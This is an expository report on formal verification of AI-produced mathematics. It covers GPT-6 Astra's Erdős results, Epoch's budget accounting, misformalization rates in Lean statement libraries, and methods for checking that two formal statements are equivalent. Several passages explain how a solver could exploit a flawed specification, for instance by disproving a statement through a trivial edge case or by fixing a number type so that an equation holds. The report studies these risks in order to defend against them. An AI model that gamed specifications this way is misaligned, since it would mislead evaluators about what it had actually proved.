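Problem 1 shows why a benchmark should accept disproofs as well as proofs. Take n positive integers, none larger than N, such that no two subsets have the same sum. Powers of two have this property, since the subsets of {1, 2, 4, 8} produce each total from 0 to 15 exactly once. The set {3, 5, 6, 7} has it too, and its largest member is 7 instead of 8. Erdős conjectured that N is always at least some fixed positive fraction of 2ⁿ. The conjecture dates from 1931, when he was 18, and he called it perhaps his first serious problem. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found that it is false. For every ε > 0, there are such sets with N ≤ ε · 2ⁿ. A benchmark that accepted only proofs of the conjecture would have given no credit for this result, and no system could have solved the problem.

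Problem 74 had a similar outcome. A graph is bipartite if two colours are enough to give joined vertices different colours. Erdős, Hajnal and Szemerédi considered infinite graphs in which any part with n vertices becomes bipartite after deleting at most f(n) edges. They suspected that such a graph could still need infinitely many colours, however slowly f(n) grew. Astra proved that if f(n) grows slowly enough, three colours are always enough.

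### Two conjectures in the scored run, five in all

Epoch tested five models on all 68 conjectures. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with at most $300 and 72 hours of working time. The agent and Comparator ran in separate isolated environments without internet access, and only the agent's Lean source passed between them. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

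OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch's software calculated its costs at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which were about half as high. Attempts that seemed to stop at $300 had actually cost $545 to $572. When Epoch recalculated the costs, the disproof of problem 1 came to $405, above the $300 limit, so it did not count towards the score. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that the correction was imperfect because Astra had planned its work around an incorrect budget display. Epoch still kept the limit it had already set, although this excluded a historic result.

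Epoch also made further attempts with Astra, often with more money and a different setup. Counting every attempt, Astra resolved five conjectures:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success | In the 3% score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | No |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | Yes |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | Yes |
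| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 | No |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 | No |

All the attempts cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the scored run. Another 172 attempts, spread over 56 of the remaining conjectures, produced nothing. Reporting only the five successes would make Astra look more than twice as capable as the scored run did, and would leave out most of the cost.

The strict format probably makes the models look weaker than they are. A model may find a correct argument but run out of money while writing it in Lean, particularly if Mathlib lacks a theorem that the argument needs. It also gets no credit for showing that a conjecture implies a famous open problem, which mathematicians would often regard as a definitive answer. A score of zero therefore doesn't show that a model had no useful ideas about any of the problems.

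On the web page for Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark, Epoch counted 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October 2026. The count includes Epoch's own runs and solutions from anyone else, and OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month solved many of them at once. Outside solutions don't change any model's score, because Epoch did not control the budget or the number of attempts. Future models may learn the published proofs in training, and Epoch can then compare them only on conjectures that were still open at their training cutoff. The page mentions no corrections to the 68 statements, but this is only weak evidence that they are all correct, because a faulty statement could go unnoticed until somebody solves it.

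### Challenge files written after the proof

Many AI-generated proofs had no challenge file when the work began. One example is the disproof of the unit distance conjecture, Erdős problem 90, which OpenAI announced in May 2026. The conjecture limits how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 unit apart. The proof takes 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose, according to Epoch AI. A later formalization took 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because the argument relies on a deep theorem that Mathlib lacked.

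*erdos-unit-distance-comparator* (2026) supplies a challenge file for an existing Lean library that proves the result. The file imports only Mathlib, defines the number of unit distances and states the theorem that, for every C > 0, there are arbitrarily large n for which some set of n points has more than n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs at distance 1. A second file links this statement to the theorem in the library. A reader who agrees with the challenge file can run Comparator and ignore the rest of the code. The public registry Palomar ran the same comparison for an entry dated 8 August 2026 and keeps an unalterable copy of the statement.

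Rute sees "a lot of value" in this order of work. The statement is in a small file that people can inspect, and Comparator still checks the axioms, the proof and the match between the files. These checks give the same result whether someone wrote the challenge before or after the proof.

The auditor loses evidence that nobody shaped the question around the answer. Someone who writes the challenge after the proof knows which definitions the proof uses and how much it establishes. They may copy a mistake from the proof into the challenge, and the two files will then match. Rute had asked whether software could produce challenge files from long AI-generated proofs. Böving called this "an easy trap", because the method depends on a challenge file that the auditor can trust.

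The unit distance file shows the kind of choice involved. It refutes what its creators call the "uniform-constant form" of the conjecture. A looser form says that, for every ε > 0, the number of unit-distance pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. The theorem doesn't settle that form, because the C/log log n term in the refuted bound's exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows. The creators don't overstate the result, since they name the form they refute, but a reader has to notice that the name matters.

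The loss is fairly small for a famous conjecture, since the literature contains wordings from long before the proof, but it is greater for an obscure lemma. In a thread started by Rute (2025), *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, Timothy Chow argued that an average referee would find it very hard to confirm that a Lean theorem matches a lemma in a new preprint, even with a cooperative author. As a partial remedy, Rute suggested restating the theorem independently of the solution and then using the existing proof to prove the new statement. If the person who restates it hasn't seen the Lean version, the specification is independent again, though it is still written after the proof.

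### Errors in the challenge file

If the auditor's assumptions hold, Comparator prevents substitution in Lean, including substitution through a changed definition. It does not detect a faulty specification, because it takes the challenge file as correct. In the thread on standards, Alexeev called misformalization the biggest problem when nobody is trying to cheat. Rute likewise expected many challenge files to contain mistakes.

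Epoch AI acknowledges this risk in its own benchmark. The 18 new statements are fairly simple and had passed an initial review, but the team wrote "we are not Lean experts" and was looking for more reviewers when it published the first results. The 50 older statements come from Formal Conjectures, where problems 125 and 741 had needed rewording. A related benchmark of conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) had less protection. In *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures*, its creator says that he took the formal statements as they were, that most are probably fine, and that readers should check them before relying on a result.

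Allowing disproofs makes a faulty statement easier to exploit by accident. If the author of a true conjecture forgets a condition, the Lean version may be false for a trivial reason, and a system can resolve it by finding that reason. Astra's results on problems 74 and 126 don't seem to depend on such a mistake. Adamczewski and Bloom report that the argument for problem 74 seems to work for a specific rate of growth, about log n / log log n, which the Lean statement did not require. Problem 126 requires a lower bound that grows faster than log n, and Astra's strongest proof gives one of order √n. A proof that relied on a mistake in the wording would be unlikely to give so much more than the problem required.

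Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture, shows that comparing two statements takes care. In their list of conjectures, Adamczewski and Bloom state that a graph with n ≥ k + 1 vertices and at least (k − 1)n/2 + 1 edges contains every tree (a connected graph without cycles) with k + 1 vertices. Their summary of the solution, with its variable renamed to match, requires only more than (k − 1)n/2 edges. For n = 3 and k = 2, the first wording requires three edges and the second only two.

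The two wordings are equivalent, because if a graph satisfies the weaker condition, two separate copies of it together satisfy the stronger one, and a tree found there must lie within a single copy. Comparator would still treat them as different theorems. With a minus sign in place of the plus, the first wording would be false. Two separate groups of k vertices, with every pair inside each group joined, would have enough edges but no connected piece with k + 1 vertices. If the challenge file had contained that version, Comparator would have accepted a Lean version of this short counterexample as a disproof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture.

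## Errors in hand-written formal statements: Formal Conjectures and the Annals set

Two collections of Lean statements give some idea of how often careful authors get a specification wrong. Formal Conjectures, the source of most of the FrontierMath Erdős statements, is a large public library that its contributors keep correcting. For AnnalsChallenge, a small team at Imperial College London wrote Lean statements of 50 recent theorems by hand and checked them before anyone tried to prove them in Lean.

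### Who writes and reviews Formal Conjectures

Google DeepMind released the Formal Conjectures library in May 2025 and maintains it with outside contributors. Each entry has an informal version of the problem, a few labels and a Lean theorem, usually with `sorry` in place of the proof. Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formal Conjectures* that people with both Lean expertise and knowledge of the relevant mathematics must review every contribution. The first contributors wrote their statements entirely by hand, but most contributors now use AI tools. Reviewers also ask language models to compare the Lean with its source, and DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof attempts new submissions before they enter the library.

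Contributors disagreed about AI drafts from the start. In the chat thread that Firsching (2025, *Discussion*) opened for the launch, Kevin Buzzard wrote that he would "never trust AI to state definitions and conjectures". He added that people would have to check everything so carefully that he wasn't sure they would gain anything. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician who had just used Claude to draft a statement, replied that he found editing a draft much easier than composing one.

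The library only partly separates writing the specification from producing the answer, because DeepMind also develops provers and tests them on these statements. Anyone can read a statement and propose a correction, which gives outsiders some control over what DeepMind's systems have to prove.

### What goes wrong in translation

Firsching and colleagues sorted 291 corrected misformalizations by the point at which the mistake arose:

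| State of the informal source | Type of mistake | Fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and explicit | Lean parses the notation differently from what the author expected | 9 |
| Accurate and explicit | Lean's types or operations behave unexpectedly | 103 |
| Accurate and explicit | The Lean version misrepresents the source, for example by dropping a condition | 140 |
| Accurate but lacking detail | The source relies on an unstated convention | 23 |
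| Wrong | The wording changed as people repeated it | 15 |
| Wrong | The source contains a mathematical mistake | 1 |

An unexpected feature of Lean spoiled a definition of polynomials whose coefficients are all odd:

```lean
-- first version
∀ i : ℕ, Odd (f.coeff i)

-- corrected version
∀ i ≤ f.natDegree, Odd (f.coeff i)
```

Lean assigns every polynomial a coefficient for every power of x. The polynomial 1 + x, for example, has coefficient 0 for x², x³ and so on. Because 0 is even, neither 1 + x nor any other polynomial satisfied the first version. Any theorem about "every polynomial with odd coefficients" would have been true simply because no such polynomial existed.

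The first Lean version of Problem 944 had its quantifiers in the wrong order. The problem is whether a graph with a certain property exists for every k ≥ 4 and r ≥ 1. The Lean version fixed the set of vertices before the graph was chosen, although the solver should have been free to choose the vertices too.

One error came from a convention left unstated in a problem on Ben Green's list. Green asked whether, for any two sets A and B of integers between 1 and N, each with at least N^0.49 members, some sum of a member of A and a member of B must be composite. He meant this for sufficiently large N, but the first Lean version covered every N ≥ 1. When N = 1, both sets can be {1}, and the only sum is 2, which is prime. This trivial counterexample settles the Lean version without answering Green's question.

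In 252 of the 291 cases (87%), the source was accurate and explicit, so the mistake came from translating it into Lean. That figure probably overstates the translators' share, since noticing a mistake in the source usually takes expertise in the subject. The Lean version of problem 124 also had a translation mistake, an unintended extra assumption, but Aristotle's proof happened not to use it.

Some notation can let the solver change the question. Suppose a statement reads 1 / 2 * 2 = `sorry`, and the solver has to replace `sorry` with a number. Lean infers the equation's number type from both sides, including the solver's answer. If the solver fills in the natural number 0, Lean interprets the equation in the natural numbers, where 1 / 2 rounds down to 0, and the equation is true. It is also true if the solver fills in the rational number 1. The library now declares the answer's type separately,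 which fixes the number type before the solver fills in a value.

### Why 511 fixes do not give an error rate

On 2 October 2026, Formal Conjectures contained 3,604 formalized statements, and its maintainers had merged 511 fixes for misformalizations. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) gives both figures as evidence that such mistakes are common. The ratio of fixes to statements, 14%, does not measure the share of statements that are wrong or ever were.

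Fixes and statements don't correspond one to one. One statement can need several fixes, as problem 128 did, and one fix to a shared definition can repair several statements. The number of statements also depends on what one includes. Firsching and colleagues count 7,559, partly because they include tests and supporting lemmas that the project's website hides by default. More importantly, mistakes that have been fixed don't count toward the current error rate, which depends on those nobody has found. A library whose maintainers search hard for mistakes will record more fixes than an equally flawed one that nobody examines.

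A sample avoids most of these difficulties. Firsching and colleagues report an audit of 100 statements sampled from outside the open category, which found that at least 14 were unfaithful. This matches the 14% above only by coincidence, because the audit counted mistakes that were still present. The audit also doesn't give an error rate for open problems. The categories it sampled include tests and textbook facts, which are often easier to state, but solved problems can also be easier to check because their proofs are available.

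### Fifty theorems from the Annals of Mathematics

Browning and colleagues, whose project Buzzard leads, provide a more complete record for a smaller set. They read all 207 papers that the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading pure mathematics journal, published between 2020 and mid-2026, excluding retractions and corrections. They rated each main theorem from 1 to 5 by how hard it would be to state in Lean with the current Mathlib. Over ten months they then formalized the main results of 50 papers by hand. Of these, 36 had the easiest rating, 11 had a rating of 2 and three had a rating of 3. Theorems that are easy to state can still be extremely hard to prove, and some of those in group theory depend on a classification whose proof is over ten thousand pages long.

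The team used Mathlib's definitions wherever possible, since the community had already reviewed them, and kept each Lean statement close to the published wording. Human reviewers, including mathematicians from several fields with Lean experience, then checked every statement in detail for wrong edge cases, missing conditions and misreadings of the paper.

The team ran the AI audit only after that. Claude Fable 5 examined every file, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol and then Claude Fable 5 again. The team gave each model the paper and the Lean file and asked it to look for subtle errors in the theorem or its definitions. In the prompt, the team suggested testing special cases and invited any simple proof or disproof, which would indicate a misformalization. People reviewed any changes the models proposed.

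The audit found nothing of mathematical significance for 32 of the 50 papers. For seven, it found that the published theorem lacked an assumption and was false without it. For the remaining 11, it found mistakes in the team's formalization. So at least 22% of the files contained a mistake, even though experts had written them by hand and reviewed them in depth. If the files for the seven papers with false theorems also lacked the missing assumptions, which seems likely, 18 of the 50 files needed a correction.

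The paper doesn't describe the 11 mistakes or say how serious they were, so the 22% may include some that would hardly have mattered. It also doesn't report how many mistakes the human review had already removed or how many false alarms the models raised. The rate might be higher for theorems that are harder to state, because they need more new definitions.

The team fixed every problem before release and has learned of no further misformalizations since. By 2 October, about six weeks after the set went live on LeanEval, outside teams had submitted accepted proofs for 40 of the 50 papers. These proofs rule out missing conditions that would make the statements false, but a statement that is accidentally too weak would be provable too.

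Buzzard's 2025 objection concerned AI systems that write formal statements, whereas the audit used AI systems to check statements that people had written. A false alarm from an AI checker wastes some of a reviewer's time, but a mistake in an AI-written draft can end up in the specification.

### A published theorem that fails when a logarithm is zero

One of the seven incomplete theorems comes from *Thresholds versus fractional expectation-thresholds* by Frankston, Kahn, Narayanan and Park (2021). Take a finite set X and form a random subset by including each element independently with probability p. Let F be an increasing family of subsets, which means that adding elements to a member of F always gives another member. The threshold p_c(F) is the value of p at which the random subset belongs to F with probability 1/2. The theorem says that

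p_c(F) ≤ K · q_f(F) · log ℓ(F).

Here K is a constant that works for every family, and q_f(F) is the fractional expectation-threshold of F. A member of F is minimal if removing any of its elements leaves a set that is not in F, and ℓ(F) is the size of the largest minimal member.

Let X = {1, 2}, and let F contain all the non-empty subsets of X. The minimal members are {1} and {2}, so ℓ(F) = 1. Since log 1 = 0, the right-hand side is zero whatever the values of K and q_f(F). The random subset is empty with probability (1 − p)², so the threshold satisfies (1 − p)² = 1/2, which gives p_c(F) = 1 − 1/√2 ≈ 0.29. The theorem as printed would give 0.29 ≤ 0, which is false. Adding the assumption ℓ(F) ≥ 2 excludes this case.

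The missing assumption does no harm to the mathematics, and a specialist would supply it without thinking. But if a Lean file copied the printed theorem exactly, an AI system could disprove it with a two-element set.

Most of the other slips are similar. A theorem by Manjul Bhargava on random polynomials needs n ≥ 3 because it is false for n = 2, and a bound by Larry Guth and James Maynard may fail at T = 1. Browning and colleagues list slips in nine papers. Their human review caught two, a definition with "least" in place of "greatest" and a condition that certain sets are measurable. That leaves seven papers, the same number in which the AI audit found missing assumptions. The reviewers may have missed these gaps because people who know a field tend to read its conventions into a theorem automatically.

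Some conventions cannot be inferred from the paper. A "solution" of a differential equation, for instance, can satisfy the equation in the ordinary sense or only satisfy a weaker version of it. When the meaning was unclear, the team asked the people who wrote the paper, and the acknowledgements list 12 who answered.

### Ways to check a single statement

The easiest check is to test a definition on cases with known answers. Testing the definition of odd coefficients on 1 + x would have exposed its error. The first tagged release of Formal Conjectures had 467 such tests and 155 supporting lemmas, together about 24% of its statements. Solved variants of open problems serve the same purpose. In the launch thread, the contributor Paul Lezeau also recommended proving that one conjecture implies another, because writing such proofs often exposes mistakes in the statements.

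A test helps only if somebody proves it, and 74 of the 467 had no recorded proof. In 2025 Kontorovich noticed that one of these, a check that a function studied by Ramanujan takes the value −24 at 2, still had `sorry` in place of a proof. Authors also tend to test the cases they have thought of, and a test of a definition cannot show that the theorem is missing a condition.

A suspiciously short proof or disproof can reveal a missing condition. AlphaProof regularly tries to prove and disprove statements throughout Formal Conjectures, and Firsching and colleagues say that its successes mainly reveal misformalizations. The search is meant to find results like the short counterexample to Green's problem at N = 1. It can miss any mistake that leaves a statement hard to prove or disprove. If somebody had written "lower density" instead of the intended "upper density" in problem 741, the statement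 would have stayed open, and nobody would have had a reason to recheck it.

Translating the Lean back into ordinary mathematics can also catch such mistakes. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses this method on a platform where people and AI agents formalize mathematics together. One AI agent is given only the Lean statement and the definitions it depends on. It writes out what they literally mean, and a person compares this text with the original source. The person doesn't need to know Lean but has to confirm each statement individually.

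An example from Erdős problem 390 shows how much the person still has to judge. The statement says that, for whole numbers n < M, some set of distinct integers from n + 1 to M has product n! exactly when some such set has product M!/(n!)². For n = 3 and M = 6, the sets {6} and {4, 5} have the required products, 6 and 20. The agent pointed out that the Lean statement does not require the two sets to be complementary and that it allows n = 0. Leaving out the complementarity requirement is harmless because the integers from n + 1 to M have product M!/n!. If one set has product n!, the remaining integers have product M!/(n!)², and the same argument works in reverse. But a reviewer has to work this out, and a less careful one might ignore the remark or "correct" a sound statement.

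*EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026), a Lean library for research papers in economics and computation, also automates the comparison. One language model translates the Lean back into natural language without seeing the paper, and another judges whether the translation matches the paper's statement. A further AI audit checks how the statements fit together, because earlier checks of individual statements had missed shifts in meaning between them. People can then record their own judgements on a dashboard, but Garg says they had rarely done so when the library held 20 complete papers. The same kind of AI agent writes the Lean, translates it back and judges the translation, so the translator and judge may make the same mistakes as the writer.

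Any read-back can also miss a mistake hidden behind a familiar name. One of Garg's theorems is that a certain function is convex, as the library defines convexity. The English version would look right even if that definition were wrong, so somebody has to read the definition as well. Garg admits that he cannot tell whether the library's Lean definition of Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing between uncertain options, means what he intends. A read-back also compares the Lean with the source, so the thresholds theorem would have passed as printed.

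*Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) helps reviewers find the definitions they need to read. The tool starts from a theorem's statement and follows every definition it mentions, then every definition used inside those. It ignores whatever appears only in the proof, because the proof can't change the theorem's meaning. For one theorem about Brownian motion, a model of random movement, this reduced 227 definitions and theorems to 14.

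How much the list shrinks depends on the project. For the main theorems in a formalization of the prime number theorem, it shrank by at least 99%, since most of the code was proof. For a project on digital signatures, where most of the code was definitions, it shrank by 27% on average. The tool assumes Mathlib is correct, and the reviewer still has to judge what is on the list. Yanahama and Sannai did not measure whether a shorter list saves reviewers time or helps them find more mistakes.

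### Correcting a statement after an attempt

Suppose an AI system proves a statement, and the proof reveals that the statement was missing a condition. If the maintainers leave the statement alone, the system gets credit for answering a question nobody meant to ask. If they repair it, they write the new specification after the answer, already knowing what the system can prove.

Formal Conjectures deals with this through fixed releases. A label such as `bench-v1-lean4.27.0` identifies both a set of statements and the version of Lean. The maintainers never correct a published release. They put fixes in the next one, so anyone can see which text a system was tested on. They also keep named sets of 100 problems. The problems in each set stay the same, but their wording can change between releases. Anyone reporting a score therefore needs to name both the set and the release.

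Other projects keep similar records. The LeanEval page *A counterexample to the periodic tiling conjecture*, which covers one of the *Annals* theorems, lists version 1.0.0 of AnnalsChallenge and the exact code revision. Prove2Me allows changes to drafts but not to published theorems. EconCSLib records who or what approved each statement and when, with a digital fingerprint that no longer matches if the text changes.

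These records establish the order of events, but they cannot show that a correction was neutral. An auditor needs evidence that predates the answer to show that. The correction to Green's problem is easy to defend because his question was about large N, whatever an AI system might prove. The change from exact to upper density in problem 741 is harder to defend because the source supports several readings. It would help if maintainers published the old and new wording, the attempt that prompted the change, and their reason for making it. The first proof would then count only for the old wording, unless it also settles the new one.

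Freezing a release also preserves its mistakes. A system can still earn points for a statement now known to be too easy, and no system can prove one that is accidentally false. Firsching and colleagues inspect a statement by hand whenever a system settles an open conjecture, but not when an attempt fails. Mistakes that make a problem too hard are therefore likely to survive longer than those that make it too easy.

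AnnalsChallenge largely avoided the dilemma by completing its audit before release, so the corrections could not favour any submitted proof. The roles still overlapped somewhat, because GPT-5.6 Sol helped audit the statements and a LeanEval entry that used a version of the same model later proved 34 of the 50. The model could not change a statement without human approval, but if it misread a theorem as an auditor, it could misread it the same way as a prover. An independent second formalization would be more likely to expose the mistake.

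## Comparing two independent formalizations of the same question

In *dual formalization*, two authors independently state the same question in Lean, and their statements are then compared. If both read the question correctly, their statements should mean the same thing even if they look different. If one author forgets a condition, the other may well include it, and the comparison exposes the omission. How well this works depends on whether software can tell when two formal statements mean the same thing, and on how often two authors make the same mistake.

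### The procedure and a small example

An auditor could run a dual formalization like this:

1. Two authors, who may be people or AI systems, receive the same informal question. Each writes a Lean statement using the same version of Mathlib and sees nothing of the other's work.
2. A prover assumes version A and tries to prove version B. It then assumes B and tries to prove A.
3. If both proofs succeed using only permitted steps, the auditor freezes one of the versions as the specification.
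4. If either proof fails, a person compares both versions with the source.

Comparator is no help in step 2, because it accepts only identical statements and two authors will rarely write the same text.

As an example, take Legendre's conjecture, which says that for every positive integer n there is a prime between n² and (n + 1)². Suppose the two authors write:

```lean
-- version A
∀ n : ℕ, 0 < n → ∃ p : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ n ^ 2 < p ∧ p < (n + 1) ^ 2

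-- version B
∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ n ^ 2 < p ∧ p < (n + 1) ^ 2
```

Version B also covers n = 0, where it requires a prime between 0 and 1. There is none, so B is false. The prover easily derives A from B, since a claim about all natural numbers covers the positive ones. Its search for a proof of B from A fails, because A gives the required prime for every positive n but not for n = 0. A person who looks at the failed case will find the missing condition and correct B.

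The same omission can be harmless elsewhere. One way to state the twin prime conjecture is that for every n there is a prime p > n such that p + 2 is also prime. If A requires n > 0 and B doesn't, A still implies B, because the prime that A supplies for n = 1 also works for n = 0. Comparing the texts would reveal a difference in both pairs, but a prover can prove that the two statements in this one are equivalent.

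Two versions can differ without either author having made a mistake. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (2025) notes that two acceptable translations of the same text need not be equivalent. For Erdős problem 741, if one author had written "upper density" and the other "lower density", comparing the versions would have shown, before any AI system answered, that somebody had to choose. An author working alone can settle on one reading without noticing that there is another.

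### Why a failed proof does not show a difference

In the Legendre example, the prover cannot determine whether the two versions are equivalent, though a person can see the difference between them in a minute. Since B is false, "A implies B" holds only if A is false too. Proving the versions equivalent would therefore refute Legendre's conjecture, and proving that they are not equivalent would establish it.

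More often, the versions are equivalent but the prover fails to find the proof. Most of the evidence comes from a closely related task, grading an AI system's translation against a trusted reference. A common test, BEq (bidirectional extended definitional equivalence), looks for a proof in each direction with help from a language model. In *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*, Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024) replaced the model with a fixed set of proof strategies that run on an ordinary processor. They tested the result, BEq+, on ProofNetVerif, their collection of 3,752 translations of undergraduate exercises that people had labelled as correct or incorrect. BEq+ confirmed 48.3% of the correct translations, compared with 30.9% for a simpler version.

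The original BEq also misses many correct translations. *Generalized Tree Edit Distance (GTED)* (2025) reports that BEq confirmed 47% of the correct translations in a sample of competition problems and only 16% in a sample of undergraduate exercises. BEq accepted almost no incorrect translations in either sample.

Research mathematics is harder still, because authors often have to define new objects. Zhao, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *FYAN*, had two AI systems translate 143 theorems from theoretical computer science. BEq+ certified only five translations from one system and eight from the other, mainly because it cannot match types that two authors have declared separately. If each author defines a structure for circuits, Lean treats the two as unrelated types even if the definitions are identical. Of the 143 reference statements, 91 declare a type of their own. Authors could avoid the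 problem by agreeing on the definitions beforehand, but then a mistake in a shared definition would appear in both versions.

### Why two true theorems are always equivalent

Logical equivalence also has the opposite weakness of accepting too much. "P implies Q" is true whenever Q is true, whatever P is, so a prover can ignore P and prove Q directly. Any two theorems with known proofs are therefore provably equivalent. *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 1 + 1 = 2 and Fermat's Last Theorem, which have been provably equivalent in Lean since Anthropic's proof.

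Any two false statements are also equivalent, because a false statement implies every statement. For example, version B of Legendre's conjecture is equivalent to Fermat's Last Theorem with the word "positive" removed, since both fail at zero.

A better prover makes this problem worse because it can prove or refute more statements directly. In *SemantEq*, Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026) asked the language model GPT-5.6 Sol to prove equivalences for 104 pairs of statements that differed in meaning. With two of the four prompts they tried, the model produced valid proofs in both directions for 43 and 45 of the pairs.

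For an open problem, the shortcut works only if the prover can settle one of the versions. A plain equivalence proof is therefore worth more before anyone has solved the problem, which is another reason to compare the versions before the answering system starts work.

### Restricting the steps of an equivalence proof

BEq and BEq+ limit the proof methods and check whether the proof mentions the assumed statement by name. But a proof can mention an assumption without needing it. BEq+ accepted 94% to 96% of the pairs that Yu and colleagues chose for being unrelated but logically equivalent.

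SemantEq instead defines which steps may turn one statement into another:

| Permitted step | Example |
|---|---|
| Logical rearrangement | "If p and q, then r" becomes "if p, then if q, then r" |
| Rewriting with an equation or an "if and only if" theorem from the library | "n is even" becomes "2 divides n" |
| Change of variables | A claim about every n becomes the same claim about m + 1 for every m |
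| Structural weakening | "For every n" becomes "for every n greater than 0" |

A change of variables or a weakening may lose information, so the test requires a chain of steps in each direction. In the Legendre example, a weakening leads from B to A. Returning from A to B would mean dropping the condition 0 < n, which the rules allow only if the remaining conditions in A imply it, and they do not. SemantEq inspects the proof term, the full record that the kernel checks, to determine whether the proof actually used the assumed statement.

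Li and colleagues compared their program with BEq+ on 1,303 pairs from ProofNetVerif. Their program accepted 242 of the 369 equivalent pairs (65.6% recall) and none of the 934 non-equivalent pairs. BEq+ accepted 228 equivalent pairs (61.8%) and ten non-equivalent ones. These figures use the team's revised labels, which changed 102 pairs, all from equivalent to non-equivalent. The team reviewed 88 of those pairs because its own tools had not accepted them. People made every final decision, but choosing pairs for review this way could only improve the program's apparent recall. Under the original labels, its recall was 51.4%, compared with 48.8% for BEq+.

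Giving the program more time hardly helped, since some proofs need a new object or lemma that it isn't designed to produce. The team therefore used GPT-5.6 Sol to write the proofs and a separate program to check that every step was permitted. With the best prompt, this combination certified 330 of 407 equivalent pairs (81%) and none of the 104 non-equivalent ones. The other 19% of equivalent pairs would go to a person unnecessarily.

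Yu and colleagues use a stricter rule that compares assumptions with assumptions and conclusions with conclusions, using one consistent matching of variables. If a statement has no assumptions, the rule compares the two sides of each equation or inequality. Their program ACE returns "equivalent", "inequivalent" or "inconclusive", and requires a proof for either of the first two. ACE accepted none of the unrelated pairs that BEq+ wrongly accepted as equivalent.

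This rule classifies the two versions of Legendre's conjecture as inequivalent because A has an assumption and B has none. But it also classifies the two versions of the twin prime conjecture as inequivalent, even though they are equivalent. An "inequivalent" verdict from ACE therefore means that the statements are organized differently, and a person still has to decide whether the difference matters.

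Proving one direction is useful even when the full equivalence fails. Zhao and colleagues allow a formal statement to have weaker assumptions or a stronger conclusion than its source, provided that someone proves in Lean that it implies a faithful version. If B implies A, a proof of B also proves A, and a disproof of A also disproves B. But a disproof of B doesn't show whether A is true, as the counterexample at n = 0 illustrates.

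### Translating the same text several times

Language models can easily produce several formalizations of the same question. In *Autoformalizing Mathematical Statements by Symbolic Equivalence and Semantic Consistency*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) had a model formalize each problem up to ten times and used automated provers to group the equivalent versions. A version scored higher if its group was larger and if its translation back into English resembled the original problem.

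In one example, GPT-4 had to formalize the claim that 0.666… times 6 is 4. Two of its four translations correctly used 2/3, while the others rounded the recurring decimal to 0.66 and 0.6666. Only the two correct versions agree with each other, so grouping the translations by agreement picks out the right reading. Grouping alone would also have put the correct translation together with the worthless statement 4 = 4, so the method also needs the translation back into English. Combining the two steps improved GPT-4's accuracy by up to 7.8% and 10.7% on two sets of problems.

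This method always selects a version, even if all of them are wrong. Amazon's automated reasoning checks, released in 2025, can abstain instead. The service translates a chatbot's answer into logic several times and tests it against a formal version of a company's policy. If the translations disagree too much, it reports that the text is ambiguous. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, Bayless and colleagues (2025) report soundness above 99% for this approach, which means it very rarely certifies an invalid claim. However, soundness does not count valid claims that a system fails to certify, so a system that always abstained would have a perfect score.

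### Two authors who each err one time in ten

Suppose authors A and B each misformalize 10% of questions. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 10% × 10% = 1% of questions. If B also errs on half of the questions that A gets wrong, both are wrong on 5%. The table assumes a perfect equivalence test and, as the worst case, that two wrong versions always contain the same mistake.

| | Independent errors | B errs on half of A's errors | B errs on all of A's errors |
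|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions right | 81% | 85% | 90% |
| Exactly one wrong, so the comparison exposes it | 18% | 10% | 0% |
| Both wrong in the same way | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Share of agreed statements that are wrong | 1.2% | 5.6% | 10% |

Even at the correlation in the middle column, a second author nearly halves the error rate among agreed statements. But as the correlation rises, the authors disagree less often, even though each is just as likely to make an error. An auditor who sees few disagreements therefore cannot tell whether the authors are careful or are making the same mistakes.

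A realistic equivalence test adds to the human review work because it misses some equivalent pairs. If it misses 19% of them, as SemantEq's best combination did, it raises a false alarm on about 15% of all questions in the independent case (19% of 81%). A person would then have to review about a third of the questions, counting the 18% that contain a real difference.

### Evidence on shared mistakes

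Software engineers tested the independence assumption in *N-version programming*, where several teams write the same program separately and a vote decides between the outputs. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program from the same description. The program used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile.

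Each version first passed 200 acceptance tests and then ran on one million further inputs. Individually, the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on only about 127. On two of the inputs, eight versions failed. Some inputs were harder than others, and programmers who had never spoken to one another made equivalent logical errors on the harder ones.

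The result shows that multiplying individual error rates can greatly underestimate the joint error rate. Redundancy may still be useful, since most failures affected only one version.

Language models share mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. On a four-option question, two models choosing at random among the three wrong options would agree a third of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even if they came from different developers. The tests were mostly multiple-choice, so the 60% does not carry over directly to Lean statements, which can go wrong in many more ways.

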